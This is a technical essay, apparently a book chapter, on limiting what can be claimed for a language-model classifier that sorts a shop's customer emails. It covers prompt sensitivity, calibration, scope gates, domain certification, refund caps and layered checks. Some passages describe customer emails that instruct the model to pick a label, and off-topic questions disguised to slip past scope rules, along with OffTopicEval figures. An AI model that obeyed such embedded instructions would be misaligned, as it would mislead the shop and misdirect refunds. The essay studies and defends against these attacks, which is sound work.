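A defender of fixed label sets can reasonably reply that a deployment uses one prompt, with one label order and one separator, which the developer chooses once, tests and then leaves alone. A model that would answer differently if the label list were reversed does no harm if nobody reverses it. On this view, sensitivity to prompts is a design choice, and the accuracy of the deployed configuration is what matters.

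This reply is right about the wording and order of the prompt. It also explains why a high flip rate in a study does not rule out a competence claim for one fixed prompt. The shop can even use the sensitivity by trying several versions and keeping the best, provided that it measures that version on fresh emails, because the version that does best on one sample probably did so partly by luck.

But freezing the prompt fixes only part of the model's input. The input also includes the customer's email, and nobody controls its formatting. One customer might write a single paragraph, while another sends a numbered list below a forwarded conversation and a legal disclaimer. Customers may also give the same details in a different order, such as "late and cracked" or "cracked and late". If a separator between examples can change the scores, a separator inside an email might too. None of these studies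 varied the formatting of the text to be classified, so the size of this effect is unknown.

An accuracy test on real emails partly covers variation in format, because the sample contains disclaimers and numbered lists in their usual proportions. But the result may not hold if those proportions change. If a popular mail program starts to remove line breaks, for example, thousands of emails may suddenly change format without any change in what customers want. The shop can prepare by making harmless edits to real emails, such as removing signatures, joining lines or swapping the order of two complaints, and counting how many labels change. This requires no checked labels and tests variation that the classifier will meet in use.

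The labels can also change. Viator's list includes "Other Experiences", and managers review the products that receive it and decide whether they need a new label. A shop that notices many parcels with parts missing might add "missing item". Adding a label to the prompt changes the text from which the model computes every score, so a billing question could get a different label because of an unrelated option, whereas in ordinary rule-based software a new category with its own rule need not affect emails that don't match the rule. The shop should run its old test emails through the new prompt and check every email whose label changes to something other than "missing item".

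If the shop changes models, it may also have to retune its prompt. Wang and colleagues combined the settings that were most accurate for Qwen3-8B and applied them to other models. With these settings, the label-order flip rate was 28% for Qwen3-8B and 45% for Ministral-3-8B, a model of the same size.

### Averaging over label orders

Instead of choosing one order, the shop can run each email with several and average the scores. If *p*(*k* | *x*, *π*) is the score of label *k* for email *x* when the list has the order *π*, the average over *n* orders is

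*p̄*(*k* | *x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *p*(*k* | *x*, *π*)

Five labels have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. If the shop averages over all of them, the result cannot depend on the starting order, because every starting order leads to the same 120 lists. A simpler version uses only five orders, moving the first label to the end each time so that each label occupies each position once. This balances out a simple preference for some positions, but the result may still change under some reorderings.

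Suppose the late and cracked kettle would get 40% for "damaged item", 30% for "late delivery", 15% for "return", 5% for "billing question" and 10% for "other" if position had no effect. Suppose also that the model doubles the weight of whichever label comes first. After renormalisation, the two leading labels get these scores:

| First label in the list | Damaged item | Late delivery | Label chosen |
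|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | 31% | 46% | Late delivery |
| Damaged item | 57% | 21% | Damaged item |
| Return | 35% | 26% | Damaged item |
| Billing question | 38% | 29% | Damaged item |
| Other | 36% | 27% | Damaged item |
| Average | 39% | 30% | Damaged item |

A shop that always listed "late delivery" first would mislabel this email every time. The average is close to the scores without the position effect.

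Using five label orders takes five requests per email instead of one. For 3,000 emails a week, that is 15,000 requests, compared with 360,000 for all 120 orders. The shop also needs the label probabilities, which some suppliers hide, as Hu found with GPT-5.4 mini. Without them, it can use the most common label from the five runs. Here four runs agree and one differs, and the shop could send every email with such a disagreement to a clerk. Hu found that agreement among five repeated samples was a poorer guide to errors than token probabilities, so the shop should check that the emails on which runs disagree do contain more mistakes.

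Averaging does not correct a misunderstanding that occurs in every label order. If the model takes "I'm sending it back because it's cracked" for a plain return, it may do so in all five orders. Wang and colleagues averaged Qwen3-8B's answers from the normal and reversed scales, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. They averaged the category numbers, which makes sense on a scale from negative to positive but not for the shop's categories, since a value halfway between "damaged item" and "return" has no meaning.

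### Calibration with a blank email

Calibration tries to estimate the model's bias towards each label and divide it out. In contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer replaces the text with something empty, such as "N/A", and records the resulting scores *p*₀(*k*). The corrected score for a real email is proportional to

*p*(*k* | *x*) / *p*₀(*k*)

If "late delivery" is listed first, with the same doubling and no other bias, a blank email would score 33% for "late delivery" and 17% for each other label. Dividing the kettle email's scores of 46% and 31% by these and renormalising gives 30% for "late delivery" and 40% for "damaged item", which removes the position effect exactly. This correction takes one extra request for each version of the prompt, however many emails are classified.

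The correction assumes that a blank text favours no label, but a blank email to the shop belongs under "other". Suppose the model gives it 80% for "other" and 5% for each remaining label. A customer then asks about job openings, which also belongs under "other", and the model gives 70% to "other", 15% to "billing question" and 5% to each of the rest. Dividing by the blank scores turns 70% into 0.875 and 15% into 3, so the corrected label is "billing question". The error arises because the model correctly gave "other" a high score on the blank email. The shop could use a varied set of neutral emails instead, but it would have to decide what counts as neutral when "other" covers everything that doesn't fit the remaining labels.

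Published results on calibration are mixed. Pecher and colleagues found that it helped somewhat less, and less consistently, than adding examples. In tests by Wang and colleagues, contextual calibration lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 2.9 points and raised its label-order flip rate by 3.3 points. PriDe, a method that estimates position bias from a few real texts in different orders, raised accuracy by 0.9 points and the flip rate by 0.7 points. Another procedure used more computation but did better, lowering the flip rate by 18.1 points and accuracy by only 0.7 points. The researchers showed the model one example per category, asked which was closest to the new text, and took a majority vote over five sets of examples.

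"Calibration" can also mean making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. Hu did this by fitting one temperature per model, which reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The temperature divides all of a model's scores by the same number, so their ranking and every decision stayed the same. OLMo still missed 54% of harmful items across the seven collections. Better confidence figures can help the shop set a threshold for sending emails to a clerk, but they do not make the labels less sensitive to order.

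Both corrections are specific to one list of labels. If the shop adds "missing item", calibration requires new blank-email scores, and averaging requires six rotations instead of five. The number of possible label orders rises from 120 to 720.

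## Whether the inputs to a language model can be closed off

Averaging and calibration correct only for the part of the prompt that the shop writes. To keep its claim within limits, the shop also has to restrict what customers can send to the model, or recognise inputs that don't belong.

### From menus to free text

Suppose the shop replaces its email address with a web form. The form could accept anything from a few menu choices to a full letter.

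| Type of input | Example | Possible inputs | What ordinary software can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerated values | Menus for the problem (5 options), the parcel's condition (3) and the remedy wanted (4) | 60 | Everything |
| Typed, range-checked fields | Order number, order date and amount paid | About 3.7 trillion | Type, range and agreement with the order database |
| Fixed template | A scanned returns form | Too many to count | Whether the expected boxes are in place |
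| Free text | An email | Too many to count | Length, sender and permitted characters |

A language model adds least where its inputs are easiest to close off. If the shop uses only menus, there are 60 possible inputs. Clerks can check the pipeline's answer to every one, so the competence claim needs no statistics. But the shop could then store the 60 answers in a table and do without the model.

Typed fields allow too many combinations to test them all, but testers can spread their cases across known ranges, and code can reject a date in the future. A field limited to five digits also cannot hold a sentence. A template sets where information should appear but does not control what people write. Customers add notes in the margin, and even a box for a name accepts short free text.

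The number of possible inputs to a form is the product of the possibilities for each field. If the shop adds a 200-character comment box that accepts 100 different characters, its 60 inputs become 60 × 10⁴⁰⁰. The menus then no longer limit what the model has to handle, because people may use the comment box to contradict their menu choices, raise a second complaint or ask about a job.

The model may also read a customer's email as an instruction. Training can teach it to treat the customer's words only as information, but they arrive in the same stream of text as the shop's instructions, and no separate mechanism keeps the two apart. A customer could therefore address the software and ask for a particular label. The record would still fit the schema and the $50 limit would still hold, but the label might reflect the customer's wishes instead of the facts. The same can happen with any document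 or web page that a model reads. Ice forms regardless of how a truck's software works, but someone writing an email may have a reason to mislead the model.

The shop could show the comments only to its staff, but it adopted a language model to read such comments.

### Deriving and covering a domain in aviation

Two 2026 papers from the German Aerospace Center show what engineers can do when a domain consists of measurable quantities. Both use a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are the altitude difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the closest approach and the system's previous advice.

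Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded situations. Each recorded situation *i* gets a bell-shaped score *α*ᵢ(*x*), which is 1 at that situation and falls towards 0 with distance. The combined score of a new situation *x* is

*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) … (1 − *α*ₙ(*x*))

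A situation counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers use held-back recordings to set the threshold so that it later excludes at most a chosen share of similar situations. If they also have examples from outside the domain, they narrow the nearby bell curves until those examples score low enough. In flight, a monitor can use the same score to give a warning before the aircraft leaves the domain.

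With 622,110 recorded situations, more than 99% of the test situations that the method accepted were inside the known domain. But at a threshold meant to exclude 10% of situations like the recorded ones, it accepted only 59% of the test situations inside the domain. The recordings had missed large parts of the domain. Christensen and colleagues also caution that the method shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe.

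Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, check whether tests have covered a domain. Their method has five steps:

1. Combine related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety.
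4. Divide each parameter's range into bins, with finer bins where safety depends on small differences.
5. List every combination of bins that no test has reached.

In their example, the bins had 55,296,000 combinations. Leaving out the previous advice and holding the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed reduced these to 192,000. The laws of motion ruled out many more. If the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, two aircraft more than 420 feet apart vertically can't come within 100 feet of each other in six seconds. Removing such cases, and those in which the aircraft were already moving apart, left 76,416. Existing tests had reached only 2,001 of these, or 2.6%, which is poor coverage, but the engineers now have a list of the 74,415 that remain untested.

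### What carries over to text

The shop can copy part of this. It can sort emails by attributes that software can count or look up, such as length, product, age of the order and how many order numbers appear. It can then list the combinations missing from its test set, perhaps long emails with two order numbers about a year-old purchase, and collect examples of them. Menus are even easier because their options already form a finite list.

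The step that removes impossible cases has almost no counterpart for a language model, because no law of motion limits which sentences it can receive. The shop can rule out a delivery before the order date in its own database, but a customer can still write that one happened.

Bins are also less informative for text. Two aircraft encounters in the same narrow bin are physically similar, but two 80-word emails with one order number each may have nothing else in common, since one might ask for a refund and the other might threaten a lawsuit. Stefani and colleagues point out that even in aviation, a covered bin shows only that someone tested the region, not that the system behaved correctly there.

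The membership score needs a distance between inputs, and text has no natural one. Software can turn an email into a list of numbers and measure distances between lists, but producing the lists usually takes a trained model. Christensen and colleagues deliberately left trained detectors out of their method because such a detector would need its own assurance and its own ODD, but one is hard to avoid for text. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on models trained for a single specialty, calls a formal test of whether a query belongs to a domain an open engineering problem.

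### How often models answer out-of-scope requests

The easiest substitute for a measured boundary is to describe the domain in the prompt and tell the model to refuse everything else. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each assistant's prompt listed allowed and forbidden tasks and included rules for resisting instructions inserted by users.

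The researchers gave each assistant 50 in-scope questions and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. They also had a language model disguise each exam question as an in-scope request without changing the underlying question.

The study tested 20 open-weight models, and its main comparison covers 12 of them, two from each of six families. On average, those 12 answered 88% of the in-scope questions in English, 30% of the plain off-topic questions and 74% of the disguised ones. The table shows some of them with closed models from the same study.

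| Share of questions answered | In scope | Off-topic, plain | Off-topic, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 30% | 96% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 1% | 71% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 0% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 2% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 92% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 0% | 1% |

The best closed models came close to a usable boundary, and newer models may do better. But a buyer can't tell from a model's general ability how well it will stay within scope. *OffTopicEval* found large differences between models that were all good at recognising in-scope questions. *ScopeBench* (September 2026), which tests whether security-testing agents stay within stated limits, found significant differences between models of nearly equal capability.

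One failure can also lead to more. After Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, answered one disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate for undisguised ones fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. The shop can avoid this by starting a new request for every email.

Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after the user's message. One version told the model to forget the text above, focus on its original instructions and then respond. This raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still answered 98% of in-scope questions. For Gemma-3 (27B), the same reminder raised refusals from 18% to 69% but cut in-scope answers from 74% to 37%. A second version asked the model to restate the question in its shortest form before answering. It helped Llama-3.3 less than the first version did, but helped Phi-4 slightly more. Either version raised GPT-5's refusals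 of disguised questions from 63% to about 74%.

These reminders are easy to add and sometimes very effective, but a deployer has to measure how they affect legitimate requests in every language it serves. In Hindi, the first reminder cut Mistral's in-scope answers from 67% to 19%.

The shop's model could not answer an exam question, because the mask lets it output only a record. The equivalent failure would be giving an out-of-scope email an ordinary label and a refund. *OffTopicEval* doesn't test for that failure, so the shop needs out-of-scope emails in its own test set.

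### Gates in front of the model

Another option is to check whether each input is within the intended domain before the model answers, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. This is the closest counterpart to a vehicle detecting that it has left its domain.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, use the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads a request. They train a simple classifier on the numbers from one layer, with examples from inside and outside the service's scope. It gives each request *x* a score *S*(*x*), which is higher if the request looks out of scope. They then set a rejection threshold *τ* using *M* in-scope requests that they had held back from training. If later in-scope requests are drawn in the same way as these, an assumption known as exchangeability, then

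P(*S*(*x*) > *τ*) ≤ *ε* + 1/(*M* + 1)

where *ε* is the share of in-scope requests that the operator is willing to reject. With *ε* at 5% and 199 held-back emails, the shop would wrongly reject at most 5.5% of in-scope emails on average. But the inequality sets no limit on how many out-of-scope emails get through.

The number of outside texts a gate catches depends on how different they look from the texts the service handles. When the service handled film reviews and the outside texts came from a translation dataset, most versions of the gate caught nearly all of them. When the service handled travel requests and the outside texts were about banking, the best version caught 94%. In the hardest test, the service handled 38 kinds of bank request and the gates had to reject 39 other kinds. They caught only 4% to 18% of these, compared with about 5% for rejecting requests at random at the same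 rate. A separate comparison on one model gave much better results for bank requests, so performance on such narrow boundaries seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

Three of the five scoring methods also rejected valid requests because of their wording, turning away 73% to 100% of bank requests that a language model had rephrased. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the rephrased requests weren't drawn the same way as those used to set the threshold. But it shows that a request can have unfamiliar wording and still be supported.

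In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) train a gate on in-scope text alone, so they need no out-of-scope examples. The gate tracks how a model's internal features change from layer to layer and flags unusual sequences. It worked well on distant topics but poorly on a collection with 150 narrow kinds of request. To catch 95% of the out-of-scope requests in that collection, the gate would have rejected 83% of the valid ones when based on a two-billion-parameter model and 48% when based on a nine-billion-parameter model.

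Some of the gate's errors arose because the boundary between subjects was unclear. When business news was in scope and technology news was not, the technology articles most likely to pass were about company earnings and acquisitions. An article on a computer maker's quarterly loss belongs to both subjects, whatever its label. The operator has to decide how to treat such cases, because better detection can't settle them.

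A gate can also reveal a change in the whole stream of requests, even if it is unreliable on single ones. Suppose it should reject at most 5% of in-scope emails. Using the method that Li and colleagues describe, the shop could start a running score at 1, multiply it by 4 for each rejected email and by 0.84 for each accepted one, and raise an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the chance of rejection never exceeds 5%, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the shop watches. The method can detect a change only if the gate rejects more of the new emails, which it often failed to do with the narrow bank requests.

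The shop's most dependable checks use facts outside the email. Its database can show whether the sender has an account and whether the order is less than two years old. Code can route any email that has an attachment to a clerk. These conditions are as measurable as wind speed, so the shop should state as much of its claim as possible in terms of them. Someone or something still has to read the email to determine whether it is about the order.

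### Domain certification

A deployer that can't close off the inputs can instead try to limit the outputs for every possible input. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) do this for free-text replies with a method called VALID.

It uses two models. A capable general model *L* writes a reply *y* to the prompt *x*, with probability *L*(*y* | *x*). A much smaller guide model *G*, trained only on text from the intended domain, then gives the reply a probability *G*(*y*) without seeing the prompt. If the reply has *N* tokens, the software accepts it only if

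log₂ [*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)] ≤ *kN*

where the deployer chooses *k*. The rule therefore rejects replies that the general model finds much more likely than the guide does. The limit grows with *N* because the gap between the two models tends to widen with each token. After a rejection the general model tries again, up to *T* times, and then the system declines to answer.

The bound follows in three steps. First, rearranging the rule shows that any accepted reply satisfies *L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ *G*(*y*). Second, the chance that a given attempt returns *y* is at most *L*(*y* | *x*) if the rule accepts *y*, and zero if it doesn't, so it never exceeds 2ᵏᴺ *G*(*y*). Third, there are at most *T* attempts. If *M*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the complete system returns *y*, then

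*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *T* · 2ᵏᴺ · *G*(*y*)

The prompt *x* does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt, including one that an attacker has designed.

Suppose that *k* is 5, the system makes one attempt, and the guide gives each of the ten tokens in a forbidden reply a probability of about one in a thousand, or 2⁻¹⁰. The bound is 2⁵⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the general model almost certain to write this reply, the software rejects the reply because the ratio is too large. The reply can pass only when the general model was very unlikely to write it. For an ordinary ten-token in-domain reply with a guide probability of 2⁻³ per token, the formula gives 2²⁰, which imposes no restriction because it is greater than 1.

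Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. When *k* was set so that the rule rejected 10% of in-domain texts, 95% of the out-of-domain texts had bounds below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical test, the general model had eight billion parameters and the guide had 184 million. The setting that best separated the two kinds of text rejected 99% of out-of-domain answers and 1% of medical ones.

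The system refuses more often when the bounds are tighter. Keeping every out-of-domain answer in the medical test set below 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15% of in-domain answers. The researchers also scored the system on a medical benchmark, counting a question as correct only if the general model chose the correct option and the rule accepted the full correct answer. The score fell from 73.4% without the rule to 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰.

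The certificate bounds the probability of each forbidden reply separately. If there are 10¹² forbidden replies and each has a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to 100, which doesn't limit the total probability because no probability can exceed 1. Nobody can list every forbidden reply, so the researchers check the worst case in a finite sample. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead estimates the total probability of harmful output with upper and lower bounds, since calculating it exactly is impossible in general.

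In the shop's record, the mask already gives zero probability to any text outside the schema. Domain certification offers a weaker guarantee for prose replies, where no grammar can describe the permitted subject.

It doesn't certify that in-domain replies are right. Because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input, it can't check whether a reply fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that replies "Once a year", which is fine if the question is how often to file a tax return but bad advice on how often to shower. Training the general model to repeat the subject of the question in its reply would help with that case. But a small guide may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. If the shop trained one on its past letters, the guide would treat "your refund is on its way" as normal whether or not the customer was owed a refund.

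## What a fixed list of actions contains and what it leaves open

If the shop can't always recognise the emails that its model will misread, it can still limit the harm from a misreading. Its software carries out only four actions: refund up to $50, replace the item, ask the customer for information, or hand the email to a person. Software outside the model can ensure that no other action occurs, whatever the model writes. This guarantee is easy to confuse with the claim that the model picks the right action, which depends on the model itself.

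### Where the limit has to be

The first claim is a containment guarantee, and it depends on the software that enforces it. An instruction in the prompt never to refund more than $50 guarantees nothing. A maximum in the schema is better, but some suppliers' software doesn't enforce it. The most dependable place to set the limit is the payment system, which can reject a larger refund however the request arrived. The model must also have no other way to get at the money, such as a password for the shop's bank account.

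The engineer Brooker (2026) describes this as putting an agent in a box, a deterministic layer of control outside the agent that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. In Brooker's account, the box can make an agent safe without making it more successful. Careful prompting raises the success rate, but it can't make an agent safe, because people use agents for their ability to find their own ways of solving a problem.

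### How much the shop can lose in a day

Suppose the shop gets 2,000 emails on a busy day after a holiday sale. If each email can trigger one refund of at most $50, wrong refunds can't exceed 2,000 × $50 = $100,000 that day. If the payment system also stops after $5,000, the cap falls to $5,000. In general, the loss *L* from wrong refunds satisfies

*L* ≤ min(*N* × *c*, *B*)

where *N* is the number of emails, *c* the limit per refund and *B* the daily limit. The shop controls *c* and *B*, but anyone can raise *N* by sending more emails, so only the daily limit gives a firm cap. It holds for any model, including one that a hostile email has misled.

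The formula covers only refunds, but replacements also cost money, and each action that costs money needs its own cap. The shop sells items for up to $500. If all 2,000 emails triggered a $500 replacement, the shop would send out goods priced at $1 million in total without breaking either refund limit.

A daily limit is also hard to enforce. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, points out that a signed token, a digital proof of permission, cannot by itself enforce a budget shared by several copies of a program. If the shop runs its pipeline on four servers and each has permission to spend $5,000, the real limit is $20,000. If a payment request gets no reply, the refund may or may not have gone out, and a retry may pay it twice. Schrock proposes a protocol that reserves money before an action and reconciles the account afterwards. The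 shop could deduct $38 from the day's budget before it sends the kettle refund, and keep that sum reserved until it knows whether the refund went out. Schrock does not claim that an action authorized this way was safe, lawful or successfully executed.

Neither the $100,000 limit nor the $5,000 limit measures how many customers get the right treatment. A program that paid $50 to the first 100 people to write, whatever they wrote, would stay within both. The daily limit can also cause mistakes. If 150 customers are owed an average of $40 on the same day, paying them all correctly would take $6,000, so about 25 of them would have to wait for a clerk. Someone who sent enough false claims early in the morning could use up the limit and make all 150 wait.

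### Free text inside a permitted action

"Ask the customer for information" is one entry on the list, but if the model writes the message, that entry covers any message it could write. The model could ask for a credit card number or promise a refund that the shop never agreed to, and the list would still have four entries and every record would still be valid.

The number of different things the software can do therefore matters more than the length of the list. That number includes the variations allowed by the arguments (the details that the model supplies with an action). A list with the single entry "run this command" is shorter than the shop's but allows almost anything. The shop can remove the free text by writing a few fixed messages, such as a request for the order number, and letting the model choose among them. Its emails will then sound stiffer, and some customers will get a question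 that doesn't quite fit their email.

Typed arguments leave a smaller opening, such as a real order number that belongs to another customer.

### Permitted actions in harmful combinations

Limits on single actions can fail when actions add up. A customer who writes twice about the same kettle might get a refund for the first email and a replacement for the second. A customer with a $400 coffee machine might collect eight refunds of $50. Each of these actions is on the list and within the limit. With four actions on the list, a customer who writes ten times could receive any of about a million (4¹⁰) sequences of actions.

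Software that remembers earlier actions can block these cases. The shop needs a rule that automatic refunds for an order never total more than $50 or the price paid, whichever is lower, and another that an order gets a refund or a replacement but not both. These checks are exact because they use the shop's own records. But they cover only the combinations that somebody thought of, and anticipating combinations gets harder as the list of actions grows. For example, a coding assistant may be allowed to copy files and publish a project. If it copies a settings file that contains a secret key into the project and then publishes the project, the key becomes public.

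A more general defence tracks the data instead of listing bad sequences. The software marks the key as secret, every copy keeps the mark, and the publishing tool rejects marked files. Some marked files will be harmless, so the tool will block some of the user's requests unnecessarily.

### What an interface leaves out about the system behind it

Even if the shop restricts every argument and every sequence of actions it can think of, "Replace the item" still sets off events in systems that the shop may not run, such as a warehouse, a courier and a fraud-detection service that flags customers with many claims. The list therefore doesn't fix the action's effects, which depend on those other systems.

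Pelov (2026) makes this limit part of a definition in *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces*, an Internet-Draft, which is a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Pelov calls a tool a bounded capability if schemas fully describe its inputs, outputs and errors under a versioned contract, so that software can check any call without interpreting it. A dynamic capability, such as a search over loose documents, takes or returns open-ended text that a model or person has to interpret. Pelov states that a bounded interface does not make the operation or its side effects deterministic.

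The draft argues that many tools agents use could be bounded, because they are ordinary database queries or web services, but that current protocols give no way to say so. Its example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Pelov finds four gaps:

- A tool can follow the standard with a schema that accepts any object at all, and nothing distinguishes it from a tool with strict schemas.
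- The party that publishes a schema is also the party whose behaviour it describes, and no one else attests that the two match.
- A tool's description can change during a session and carries no version number, so the tool that a reviewer approved may differ from the one the agent calls.
- Errors arrive as text for the model to read, with no standard place to state whether a retry is safe or what the tool has already done.

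The last gap is the most serious for the shop. If a refund fails with the message "Something went wrong, please try again", the model has to guess whether the customer has been paid. A fixed error code such as "not paid, safe to retry" would let ordinary software determine whether to retry.

Pelov deliberately proposes no mechanism, though the draft mentions a working prototype as evidence that bounded tools are feasible. It is an individual's draft that expires in January 2027, so it has no authority as a standard. A shop that buys its warehouse software can still use the draft's diagnosis to ask the supplier for fixed error codes, a version number and a written list of side effects, and then test whether the software behaves accordingly.

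### When the harm comes from doing nothing

A containment guarantee can prevent an action, but it can't ensure that a necessary one happens. Passing an email to a person is often safe, but it can leave an urgent problem waiting. Suppose a customer writes that the kettle gave someone an electric shock, and the model labels the email "return", which puts it in a queue that clerks will reach in three days. No money has moved and no limit has failed, yet the customer may use the kettle again tomorrow.

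The list itself may also be at fault, since its four actions don't include telling the customer to unplug the kettle. A shorter list gives the model fewer ways to do harm, but it may also leave out the only good response, so the shop should check what the list omits as carefully as what it allows. The shop can also set a time limit on the queue and have code send any email containing words such as "shock", "fire" or "burn" straight to a clerk. This search will miss unusual wording and catch some harmless emails about burnt toast, but it doesn't depend on the model.

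### Rules that decide and a model that reads

In the designs so far, the model chooses the action and other software can only veto it. With a deterministic core, ordinary rule-based software makes the consequential decision, and the model only gathers the information the rules need or puts the result into words. This is the strictest design that still uses a language model to read the email.

The shop would remove the action from the record and apply rules like these, in order:

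1. If the order number is missing or unknown, send the fixed message that asks for it.
2. If the order has already had a refund or replacement, pass the email to a person.
3. If the label is "damaged item", the parcel arrived within the past 30 days and the price was $50 or less, refund the price paid.
4. Otherwise, pass the email to a person.

The rules depend on the label, which has five values, and on four yes-or-no facts: whether the order exists, whether it has had an earlier remedy, whether it arrived recently and whether it cost $50 or less. That makes 5 × 2⁴ = 80 combinations, some of them impossible, and a manager can check every outcome in an afternoon. The same label and facts always lead to the same decision, and if a customer complains, the shop can point to the rule that applied.

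The model supplies only the label and the order number, since the date and the amount come from the database and the action comes from the rules. If it gets the order number right in 99% of emails and the label right in 98%, both are right in at least 97%, so at least 97% of decisions follow the shop's policy. The share may be higher, because some wrong labels lead to the same action as the right one. For example, confusing "late delivery" with "billing question" doesn't change the action under these rules.

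Under this design, the rules choose the action, but the model still has to read the email correctly. If it records a complaint about a cracked kettle as one about a late delivery, the customer will get the wrong refund. The rules also take no account of information outside their fixed inputs, so a customer who writes "please don't refund me, it's a present and I need a new one" will still get $38. If the model also writes the covering letter, it might promise a replacement that the rules don't allow, so the letter needs a template too.

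Brooker praises traditional workflows of this kind as cheap, predictable and well understood, but notes that they lack the flexibility that makes agents attractive. Giving up that flexibility seems worthwhile for the shop's refunds, because the policy is simple enough to write down. It would be a poor choice for jobs whose rules nobody can state in advance, which are the jobs people are most tempted to give to a language model.

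### Whether one layer of checks can be enough

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of checks can certify an agent, however well engineers build that layer, because some facts that determine whether an action is safe become available only after an earlier check has finished. Their example is a care robot whose planner is a language model. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The table lists the three layers, with a counterpart for the shop in the last column.

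| Layer | When it checks | What it catches on the robot | What it might catch at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before observing the world | A plan to enter rooms during rest hours | A refund that the policy excludes |
| Operational | After estimating the current situation | Room 15 closed for a clinical procedure | An order that another server has just refunded |
| Functional | While acting | A resident stepping into the corridor | A payment that stalls halfway |

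The layers are connected by assume-guarantee reasoning. Each layer's contract is that if its assumption holds, it delivers its guarantee with a stated probability. The first layer guarantees that the plan is authorised and follows policy, and the second layer assumes this. The second layer guarantees that the robot is operating within its ODD, and the third assumes this when it guarantees that the robot won't collide with anyone.

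If the three guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all of them hold satisfies

P(safe) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the three failure rates added together. With 99% for each layer, the system is safe at least 97% of the time. The exact figure is the product *p*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃, where *q*₂ is the chance that the second guarantee holds when the first does, and *q*₃ the chance that the third holds when both others do.

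Bensalem and colleagues also give a bound that adds back the chance that two layers fail together, but it does not hold in general. Suppose a single fault makes all three layers fail together 1% of the time, and they never fail otherwise. The system is then safe 99% of the time, but the formula gives 2.97 − 2 + 0.03, or 100%. This matters because layers that share one language model may well fail together. The simpler bound still holds in the example, although at 97% it is too pessimistic.

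Estimating the probabilities is the harder part, because an agent's steps depend on one another and standard statistics for independent trials don't apply. The paper lists this as an open problem. A new model also requires new estimates for every layer.

The paper argues that training complements contracts but is unlikely to make such layers unnecessary, given the demands of certification. It agrees with engineers who prefer yes-or-no guarantees to probabilities where such guarantees are achievable, as with the shop's $50 limit, but considers them out of reach for a whole system that includes a language model and an unpredictable environment. Because the three rounds of checks take time, the proposal covers only agents that plan more slowly than the checks run. The paper concedes that a layer that blocked every action would count as safe, and it has no theory of the trade-off between safety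 and usefulness. It does cite experiments in which one system, VeriGuard, stopped nearly all attacks without much loss of useful work.

The claim that three layers are "structurally required" is weaker than it sounds because, as the paper acknowledges, a single program could contain the same three stages, checking the plan, then the surroundings, then the movement. The result therefore concerns when checks happen more than how many components there are. Timing matters for the shop too. A check made when the model writes the record can't detect that another server refunded the same order a second later. The payment system has to check again at the moment of payment, and that check works only if the order number is right.

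### Utah's acne prescriptions

A medical pilot in Utah limits an AI to a fixed list of treatments. In October 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the system works from facial images and structured clinical data and can select only from preapproved treatment pathways. It offers adults topical treatments (those applied to the skin) and no oral drugs. The reports don't describe it as a language model, but a list of permitted treatments works the same way for any kind of AI.

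If other software enforces the list, no photograph or answer on the form can lead to an opioid prescription. In Utah's separate pilot with the company Doctronic, the AI may renew prescriptions but may not issue new ones, change treatment plans or handle controlled substances, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

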